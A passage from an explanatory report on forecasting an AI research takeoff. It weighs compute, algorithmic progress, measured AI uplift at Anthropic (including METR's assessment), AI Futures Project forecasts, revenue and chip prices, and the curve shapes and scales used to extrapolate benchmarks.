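The size of the training runs may explain part of the spread. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, about ten million times fewer than 10^26, and many new methods help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical technique that cuts the compute needed by 10% at 10^20 operations and by a factor of four at 10^25. Algorithmic efficiency then depends on the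 size of the training run, so the formula for effective compute can't treat the two as separate trends. Some of the progress that forecasters credit to algorithms would stop if training runs stopped growing. Davidson guesses that the effect on a software-driven takeoff is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, but wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

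Sixfold gains would bring the crossing in the worked example forward from 5.9 years to 4.5. They would also make spending less important, since halving its growth would delay the crossing by about ten months instead of 17. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's view that as AI does more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow.

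### Compute for experiments

Defenders of compute as an indicator reply that better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need chips. Kaplan agrees at least that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. On this view, forecasters have been tracking the compute used in the largest training runs when they should have been tracking the compute used for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training models takes only a tenth of research compute. If so, a developer could greatly expand its experiments without any change in the size of its largest training run.

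In the worked example, halving spending growth delays the crossing from 5.9 years to 7.3 if algorithms keep improving threefold a year. If algorithmic progress instead slows in proportion to compute, as in the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, the crossing moves to 9.3 years.

How far extra researchers could make up for scarce compute is the main point in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which

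software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling compute alone then speeds up progress by 37%. Ten times as much labour, human or automated, speeds it up 3.5-fold, still enough for a sharp acceleration. METR had attributed 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers give a company reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that counting this extra compute separately brings AI's share below half.

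To forecast from research compute, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their chips between experiments, training and customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers disclose this split and auditors verify it. They also estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of compute. By Greenblatt's formula, cutting that share to 15% would roughly halve the speed of software progress if labour stayed the same.

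## Forecasting from AI's effect on research and revenue

Greenblatt's formula has two inputs, compute and labour, and AI would supply most of the labour in a takeoff. Some forecasters therefore measure how much AI already helps its developers and extend that trend. This is the only indicator that directly tracks the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI.

The levels are also easier to interpret. Nobody knows at which ECI score a takeoff would begin, but AI research going twice as fast because of AI is recognisably part of one. Anthropic's safety policy uses that level as a threshold, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that automation plausibly caused the increase (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

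Nobody can observe what researchers would have achieved without AI. Most estimates come from asking researchers or from data that only the developers hold. Revenue is an outside check, because customers have to pay. Todd adds that competition from open models makes prices more likely to understate AI's value than to overstate it. Revenue also pays for more compute, so it is part of the feedback loop.

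### Why a large uplift gives a smaller speed-up

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of the people who use it. The pace of progress is the speed at which AI itself improves, relative to a past period. In spring 2026, Todd estimated that labour uplift at Anthropic was about 1.6 and that this made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

Two things reduce the effect. AI assistance supplies no extra compute for experiments, so by Greenblatt's formula an uplift of 1.6 speeds up software progress by a factor of only 1.6^0.55, or 1.3. Capability also depends on the size of training runs, which faster researchers don't change. If software accounts for two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, 30% faster software progress raises the overall pace by 20%, which is Todd's figure.

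| Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall pace, if software is two-thirds of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Cotra starts from a doubled pace and works back to the labour uplift behind it. For the pace to double, software progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally, the labour uplift has to be the square of that speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused, Cotra estimates a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

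Even that may be too low, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Human staff numbers keep growing at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to sustain the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift might be about 10 after several months of fast progress.

### Measuring uplift

The simplest method is to ask researchers how much more productive AI makes them. In February 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported a median productivity uplift of 2x from Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, the geometric mean for Mythos Preview was 4x. Read literally, a 4x uplift means AI is as valuable as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses this interpretation and calls such an uplift very unlikely. Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, preferred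 the estimate of 1.6x that Todd adopted.

There is good evidence that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. A METR experiment in early 2025 found that open-source developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers a year later, the median worker reported a threefold gain in speed, but median gains in the value of the work ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that their project doesn't much need. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group.

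METR (2026) identified further problems with Anthropic's surveys in a May review of the company's February risk report. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

Output is an alternative to opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The company itself warns, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) worked out what it might imply. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that research output is the product of the two kinds of work, each raised to its share of the time. Then

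uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Kwa tried other assumptions about how easily extra code can replace other work, and the estimated uplift mostly stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. Adjusting for wordier code lowers it further. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that figure was very uncertain. Dividing by it leaves 4.4 times as much code and an uplift of about 2. Kwa settles on 2.5 but notes that some METR colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

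### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published a more direct measurement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models at no charge. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

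The main measurement is the growth of AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the growth rate as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. METR puts the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval assumes one way of analysing the benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses, including ones that estimated the tests' difficulty differently, gave ratios from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

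Including unreleased models strengthens the result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR then had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It guessed about 80% as of October 2026, and thought other factors had probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast:

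1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

The result depends heavily on the 80% figure. Tadepalli counts the extra compute for experiments separately and puts AI's share below half, which would make the AI-driven pace less than 1.45.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing this material could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the disagreement.

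Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion as METR's, though METR used the company's data. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

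METR's guess of 80% also implies an uplift of about 10, which Cotra notes is close to the 12 that Anthropic staff now report informally. But Kwa's estimate for the second quarter was only 2.5. Measured from 1, the level at which AI gives no help, uplift would have had to grow sixfold in about five months. Kwa counted only help with code, which explains part of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests either that uplift grew very rapidly or that AI's share of the acceleration is smaller than METR guessed.

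### One company and the field

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the industry figure less reliable than Anthropic's. Epoch AI's public index showed no lasting acceleration in 2026, which fits the lower figure better.

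For a takeoff date, though, the leading company may matter more than the average. Developers use their best models internally before releasing them, so a feedback loop could start inside one company while the industry trend still looked normal. The better reason for caution is that Anthropic began 2026 slightly below the industry trend, and a company that is catching up can improve unusually fast by adopting methods its competitors already use. That growth ends once it catches up. If the true ratio is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the AI-driven pace is about 1.3.

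### From time horizons to uplift

The AI Futures Project relied on time horizons until 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead still called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In the same update, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon needed for an automated coder, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that one judgment brings the date forward by six months, which shows the weakness of the approach.

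By August the project had changed its method, for two reasons that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon grows superexponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer greatly changes the forecast date. The project added two other ways to set the compute requirement, coding uplift and revenue. It gave uplift the most weight and kept time horizons as a third method.

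Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 makes the starting point zero when AI gives no help. If U is today's coding uplift, D is the doubling time of U − 1 and U* is the uplift that an automated coder would give, then

waiting time = D × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. Those guesses imply 4.2 doublings over 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. Raising the requirement to 32, the median in the project's full model, adds less than four months. On a time-horizon chart, by contrast, forecasters disagree about the requirement by a factor of ten or more.

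The doubling time was based partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. The project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it again to defer to more cautious researchers.

Using the surveys this way partly answers the objection that people exaggerate. If staff overstate U − 1 by the same factor every time, the doubling time is still correct, but the starting level is too high. Using Greenblatt's 1.6 instead of the surveyed 4 makes U − 1 five times smaller and delays the date by almost a year at Kokotajlo's doubling time. With an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest credible value, the wait is 44 months instead of 21. The method also fails if exaggeration grows as AI tools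 become more popular, and no survey has tested for that.

The project found that a leading developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Its forecasters then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for extra confidence. But he had guessed the main inputs to each method, so the agreement reflects his expectations as much as the three series.

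### The November forecasts

METR's assessment appeared less than three months later and contradicted the August model. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven pace of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Others were surprised too, including Greenblatt, who according to Mowshowitz had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year.

Lifland and colleagues responded with a set of new forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder.

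| Indicator | Curve or model | Main data | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven pace of progress | AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | METR's assessment | February 2027 (median) |
| "Research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | Straight line at the recent pace | Recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Software uplift gained per ECI point | Straight line, assuming no meaningful automation a year ago | Recent speed-up, ECI | July 2027 |
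| Software uplift gained per ECI point | Straight line, accepting staff reports | Recent speed-up, ECI, staff reports | December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks at each level of automation | Extension of the recent trend | Anthropic's internal records | Late 2027 |
| Software feedback loop | Davidson's toy model, assuming a software-only singularity | No fitted series | Sometime in 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Exponential | Staff reports | Mid-2028 |

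The table has seven rows but far fewer independent pieces of evidence. The first four all depend on the recent acceleration, for which METR's assessment is the main evidence. The research-taste row is also a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the project used the full model to judge which settings were plausible for the simplified one. The labour-uplift row and the December version of the ECI row rely on the same staff reports. The data on automation levels are separate, but they also come from Anthropic. Todd extended those data and got near-full automation by the end of 2027, so that result is not independent evidence. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several of these dates move later together.

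The earliest date, February 2027, is the median of a small and unusual group of simulation runs. The project ran its model many times and discarded every run that didn't match the pace of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of the runs reached that pace. Most of the runs it kept assume that AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a typical human researcher or better. When the project also required a pace of 1.2 in May 2026, which matches Todd's spring estimate, the date moved later because the remaining runs accelerate more gradually.

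The forecast with the latest date may be too late because it uses an exponential for labour uplift. The project thinks that may be too slow, since uplift should rise faster as AI takes over the last tasks that people still do. But the staff reports behind the forecast may overstate uplift, which would make the date too early. Nobody has measured either error well enough to know which is larger.

Everyone who wrote the update thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They named METR's report as the biggest single influence on their view. They also tried to work out why their August model had been wrong, but couldn't firmly settle on a reason. Many other forecasters moved their dates earlier after the report, though *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that many sceptics remained.

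### Revenue and its accounting

Revenue could show whether the acceleration reaches beyond benchmarks and staff surveys. In figures Todd collected, the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted that this could last, because Anthropic didn't have enough compute to serve so many customers.

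The growth rate of a total can rise even when each part grows at a constant rate. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company earns $12 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $6 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 5.7-fold in the first year and 7.3-fold in the second, only because the faster company makes up more of the total. Growth then levels off at tenfold, but a forecaster who fitted a superexponential curve to the total would predict continued acceleration. Todd's test was whether Anthropic could keep its growth rate once it had most of the revenue and could no longer gain much by taking customers from OpenAI.

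Developers can't easily game revenue the way they game benchmarks, but they can count it in different ways. A developer that sells through partners can count either the full price customers pay or only its own share. A hypothetical developer might report annual revenue of $70 billion by the first method and $50 billion by the second.

Mistaking one figure for the other has little effect on a long-range forecast. The two differ by a factor of 1.4, which moves a threshold date by about three months if revenue grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate in the AI Futures Project's late-2025 extrapolation. The mistake distorts a measured growth rate much more. At eightfold annual growth, revenue rises by a factor of 1.4 in two months, so a change of accounting method can look exactly like two months of growth at that rate. A forecaster has to count every company's sales the same way throughout the series.

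Even consistent revenue figures are limited evidence about a takeoff. Most customers pay for help with ordinary work, so revenue could grow quickly without AI research speeding up. Research could also speed up inside a laboratory before the laboratory had anything new to sell.

### The price of compute

Todd suggests the rental price of chips as another market signal. If AI could do a remote worker's job, companies would bid for the chips to run it until the price approached the value of the work. In spring 2026, renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour, and Todd estimated that each chip could run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. White-collar wages in the United States are around $50 an hour, so the rental price had room to rise by a very large amount.

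Compute prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year as chips improved, but they rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. Existing chips had become more valuable, as would happen if better algorithms let each one do more useful work.

However, the popularity of coding assistants could have had the same effect. Todd estimates that they could do an hour of human coding work for $0.30 instead of $30, and that gap creates heavy demand for chips whether or not research speeds up. A shortage of new chips would also raise prices. Rental prices are a useful check on what developers report about themselves, because they are public and everyone who needs compute has a stake in them. But Todd had only four months of rising prices, too few to fit a curve.

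## Which curve and which scale

Todd's rental prices cover only four months, which is too short to fit a curve. Even forecasters with several years of benchmark results disagree about the shape of the trend, and some doubt that the shape means much because it depends on the units of the vertical axis.

### Eight curves tested on later data

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most careful attempt to choose a curve by how well it forecasts. It used four series:

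- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizons
- a mathematics index, with problems ranging from school competitions to FrontierMath
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each series. In the table, y is the index, t is time in years and the other letters are constants.

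| Curve | Formula | How the pace changes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | One jump and one change of pace |
| Broken line | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | At most one change |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
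| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI had already taken logarithms of the time horizons, so a straight line in that series means that the horizons, measured in hours, grow exponentially, and an exponential curve means that they grow double-exponentially.

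The team prepared the data in four ways and reached the same broad conclusions with each. One version kept only models that beat every earlier model, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third carried the best score forward day by day, and a fourth drew a straight line from each record to the next, so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

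To test a curve, Epoch AI fitted it to the early part of a series and measured its error over the next six months. It then repeated the test, adding one observation each time, until the data ran out. It also reran the comparison with some of the data removed. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns counted as one of the best.

The reasoning split did best on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for WeirdML's restricted conditions, but notes that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three series that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where software can check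 answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

The reasoning split relies on hindsight. The time-horizon tests start with data up to January 2024, eight months before the first reasoning model, when nobody knew that a second line would be needed. The split describes the past well, but it can't predict the next change of pace. It also has no pole, so a forecaster who trusts it should extend the reasoning line straight ahead.

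Several accelerating curves did almost as well, and a six-month test is too short to distinguish them well. Suppose the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or 3.33 times a year, and that this rate increases each year by one doubling per year. A quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola can all match today's level, rate and acceleration. The table shows how many doublings each would add.

| Curve fitted to the logarithm | After 6 months | After 2 years | After 5 years | Pole |
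|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.67 | 6.7 | 16.7 | None |
| Quadratic | 1.79 | 8.7 | 29.2 | None |
| Exponential | 1.80 | 9.1 | 38.7 | None |
| Hyperbola | 1.80 | 9.5 | 66.7 | After 6.7 years |

After six months, the three accelerating curves give horizons that differ by less than 1%, and the straight line is only about 9% below the hyperbola. METR puts the usual error in a measured horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, with larger errors for recent models.

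### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Epoch AI's eight curves didn't include the one behind *AI 2027*. The forecasters behind that scenario gave roughly equal weight to an exponential and to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes r times as long as the last, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

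T + rT + r²T + … = T/(1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before, the curve reaches infinity after 40 months when r is 0.9 and after 80 months when r is 0.95.

| Doublings | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.95 | Months if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 32 | 26 |
| 20 | 80 | 51 | 35 |
| 30 | 120 | 63 | 38 |
| Infinitely many | Never | 80 | 40 |

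This curve belongs to the family (t_s − t)^(−q) from the earlier section on poles. Here q = 0.693/ln(1/r), which is 6.6 when r is 0.9.

The pole date depends only on T and r, so neither today's time horizon nor the horizon needed for takeoff affects it. A computational physicist who went through the *AI 2027* code in mid-2025 made this one of the main objections to the model. With the model's central inputs, T = 4.5 months and r = 0.9, the pole is 45 months from the start, around the beginning of 2029. The physicist pointed out that a starting horizon of a nanosecond would grow to a trillion years by the same date. When another reader reran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median date for a "superhuman coder" was only 2035.

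The physicist also found that the original model shortened each doubling time by exactly 10% in every run. To show how much uncertainty this left out, the physicist fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three constants. One was the shrinking-doubling curve, which fitted best with a reduction of 8.4% per doubling, and the other had a quadratic in its exponent. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

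The model also assumed that AI would speed up research. It applied this speed-up to every curve, so even its "exponential" was superexponential. The formula for the speed-up, when run backwards, implied a much larger effect since 2022 than the 3–30% that one of the forecasters had estimated.

Two members of the AI Futures Project replied. They paid the critic a $500 bounty, accepted several corrections and agreed that a chart they had shared widely didn't represent the model's typical runs. By then they had also updated the model to allow for uncertainty about the 10%. But they defended using judgment where no data exist, and challenged critics to produce a better model.

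Their main argument for shrinking doubling times is that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, because it takes few new skills. The physicist doubted this, since AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. The two forecasters added that even without shrinking doubling times, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be more than 10% likely if the rest of the model was right.

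Neither side had data on year-long tasks, and none exists yet. A fit to horizons of minutes or hours can't show whether such tasks need fewer new skills. The forecasters' argument might justify a curve that starts to bend at long horizons, which their updated model allows, but it doesn't justify the specific reduction of 10% per doubling.

Early results fell short of the published chart. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a reply noted that the *AI 2027* chart showed 4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5, measured by METR in December, had an 80% horizon of about 27 minutes, estimated from its 50% horizon and the 80%-to-50% ratio in *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*. The formula with the model's central inputs gives only about an hour for that date, so the chart accounts for much of the miss.

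By autumn 2026 the gap had narrowed. Naam found that, at 80% reliability, the scenario's curve was 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon on real work, and estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times that horizon. The scenario was therefore about 3.4 times too high even by the benchmark estimates, or six months early at the current pace. The simple exponential that the physicist preferred has been too low, because horizons have grown much faster than METR's original seven-month trend.

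The recent pace doesn't show which curve shape is right. From April 2025 to November 2026, the shrinking-doubling formula gives 5.2 doublings, an average of one every 3.6 months. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is also about 3.6 months, but a steady exponential at that rate would match it just as well.

### The S-curve and what happened next

Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to 15 leading models from METR's data. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is biased towards the S-curve because METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, while Ge and colleagues measured both errors on the raw values. The comparison on the online forum had a similar mismatch. The S-curve also has one more constant than the exponential, and the team tested it on the same points they had used to fit it. They acknowledge both problems.

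The curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, 6 June 2025. The best measured horizons around then were 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 110 minutes for Grok 4, which came out in July. The ceiling is therefore between three and four hours.

METR's data already cast doubt on that ceiling. The last of the 15 models was GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from November 2025, but in December METR had published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The 95% interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes, so this result alone didn't rule out the curve. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Even the lower end of that interval is above the ceiling. By November 2026, leading models could do tasks that take a person about a working week, more than ten times the ceiling.

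The paper's other model, which is harder to dismiss, multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. The team proved, for a simplified version, that the product of successive S-curves can keep growing rapidly as each new technology takes over from the last, and flattens only after the final one. In this model, an apparently exponential trend may be a series of separate breakthroughs, and continued growth depends on finding another.

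This model's projection stayed close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then began to level off. METR's November results show no such slowdown, although they come from a new set of tasks. However, the model allows for new breakthroughs, and unless these are defined in advance, any further growth can be attributed to one and no result will refute the model.

The *AI 2027* forecast had a similar problem with its ceiling. Its S-curve for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, used a ceiling of 2.0 that the forecasters chose. When the physicist estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fit implied that scores had almost stopped rising. The forecasters replied that this made no sense, because the fitted ceiling was about 0.5 and reference solutions already score 1.0. They were right, but they needed knowledge from outside the series to reject the fit. METR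 avoids fitting S-curves to time horizons because early data leave the ceiling so uncertain.

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the S-curve paper at the top of a list of premature plateau forecasts. The others are United Nations projections that falling birth rates would level off and energy forecasts that kept expecting solar installation to stop accelerating. In place of a fitted ceiling, Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for a process that nobody understands. If a trend has lasted for time A, the probability that it will last at least another s is

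A/(A + s)

A trend that began seven years ago therefore has a 50% chance of lasting at least another seven years, and a 22% chance of ending within two.

The examples show that a forecaster shouldn't predict a plateau just because every exponential must end eventually. But Alexander picked famous failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often plateau forecasts fail. World population is a counterexample, since its growth slowed while a hyperbola still seemed to fit.

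The 22% also depends on when the trend began. If it began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, it was about 2.2 years old in December 2026, and the chance of a change within two years rises to 48%. Lindy's law also doesn't predict whether that change would be a slowdown or another speed-up, so it doesn't support a pole.

### One trend on two axes

The straight line on the ECI and the exponential in time horizons can describe the same improvement. The line for reasoning models rises 14 ECI points a year. If the time horizon doubles with every four to five points, it doubles every 3.4 to 4.3 months, and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time falls within that range.

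The formulas explain why. METR (2026) also writes its logistic curve as

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where h is the model's time horizon and t is the task's length. The ECI formula has the same form, with capability in place of log h and difficulty in place of log t. If capability rises in a straight line and log h measures the same thing, h must rise exponentially. Asking whether AI progress is linear or exponential is then partly a question about units.

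Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing unit can settle which curve progress follows. To compare rates of progress, forecasters need a scale with equal steps, like temperature, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

Counting each added hour of time horizon as an equal advance leads to odd conclusions. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6, which were released within months of each other. The step between them would then be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale it is 1.3 doublings, which is more plausible. Lewis suggests that human working time rises exponentially with difficulty, so the exponential growth in time horizons may reflect how long hard tasks take people.

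The spacing between models on the ECI depends on which S-curve its formula assumes. A different S-curve could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The method also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine little more than the order of the models.

This could affect the apparent acceleration in 2024. Lewis estimates that benchmarks released since then separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's tasks changed in a similar way, because at about the time the trend steepened, models moved from a set of very short software actions to a set of longer tasks. If the formulas don't fully correct for the sharper tests, steady progress will appear to speed up. The ECI and time horizons would then share an error, and their agreement would be much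 weaker evidence of acceleration.

Lewis calls the case for this explanation far from conclusive. WeirdML is a single benchmark that doesn't separate models very sharply, so its straight line fits the explanation. But the line fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well, since developers haven't trained for WeirdML's conditions.

### A direct test of equal steps

Nguyen and Fithian's study of METR's tasks, described earlier, directly tests whether each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. It roughly does over most of the range METR has measured, so doublings are a reasonable unit there. The exception is between 2 and 30 minutes, which is almost four doublings on METR's chart. To check their curve, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted success on the rest. Its predictions were better on all 12 measures of accuracy than those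 of a version in which every doubling adds the same difficulty.

The flat stretch can't fully explain the 2024 acceleration, because Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores track the logarithms of METR's horizons so closely that any acceleration in one appears in the other.

But their model assumes that a given gain in ability improves the odds of success by the same factor on every task of a given difficulty, and that all tasks distinguish equally well between stronger and weaker models. Lewis questions the second assumption. The test shows that human time is a good guide to difficulty on one statistical scale, but it can't show that equal steps on that scale are equal advances in AI.

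### What survives a change of scale

Changing the scale doesn't change when a past event happened. If a model first completed half of all 40-hour tasks in November 2026, that date is the same whether the chart shows hours, doublings or ECI points. Thresholds that describe an ability are therefore meaningful on any axis. Forecasting a future crossing still requires a curve, and extending a straight line gives different dates on different axes. But because the crossing is observable, later results can show which axis worked better.

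Forecast dates for nearby thresholds also depend much less on the curve. Going from week-long to year-long tasks takes 5.6 doublings. In the hypothetical comparison above, the quadratic, exponential and hyperbola reach that level after 16 to 17 months and the straight line after 20, so they differ far less on this threshold than on 2031.

Forecasts from a simple exponential have done fairly well over such short periods. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra recalls that in January 2026 the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up. If the true figure is about 40 hours, that forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7, or less than three months of progress at the current pace.

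Claims that depend on curvature, however, can change with the scale. If an index goes from 100 to 110 to 120, progress is steady. Squaring every value gives 10,000, 12,100 and 14,400, which makes the second gain larger than the first. Taking logarithms of the original values makes the second gain smaller than the first. The models stay in the same order on all three scales, so an index that establishes only their order can't show whether progress is accelerating.

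Changing the scale can also remove a pole. If H = C/(t_s − t), H becomes infinite at t_s, but 1/H falls in a straight line and reaches zero there. The date matters only if the forecaster can say what an infinite H would mean in practice.

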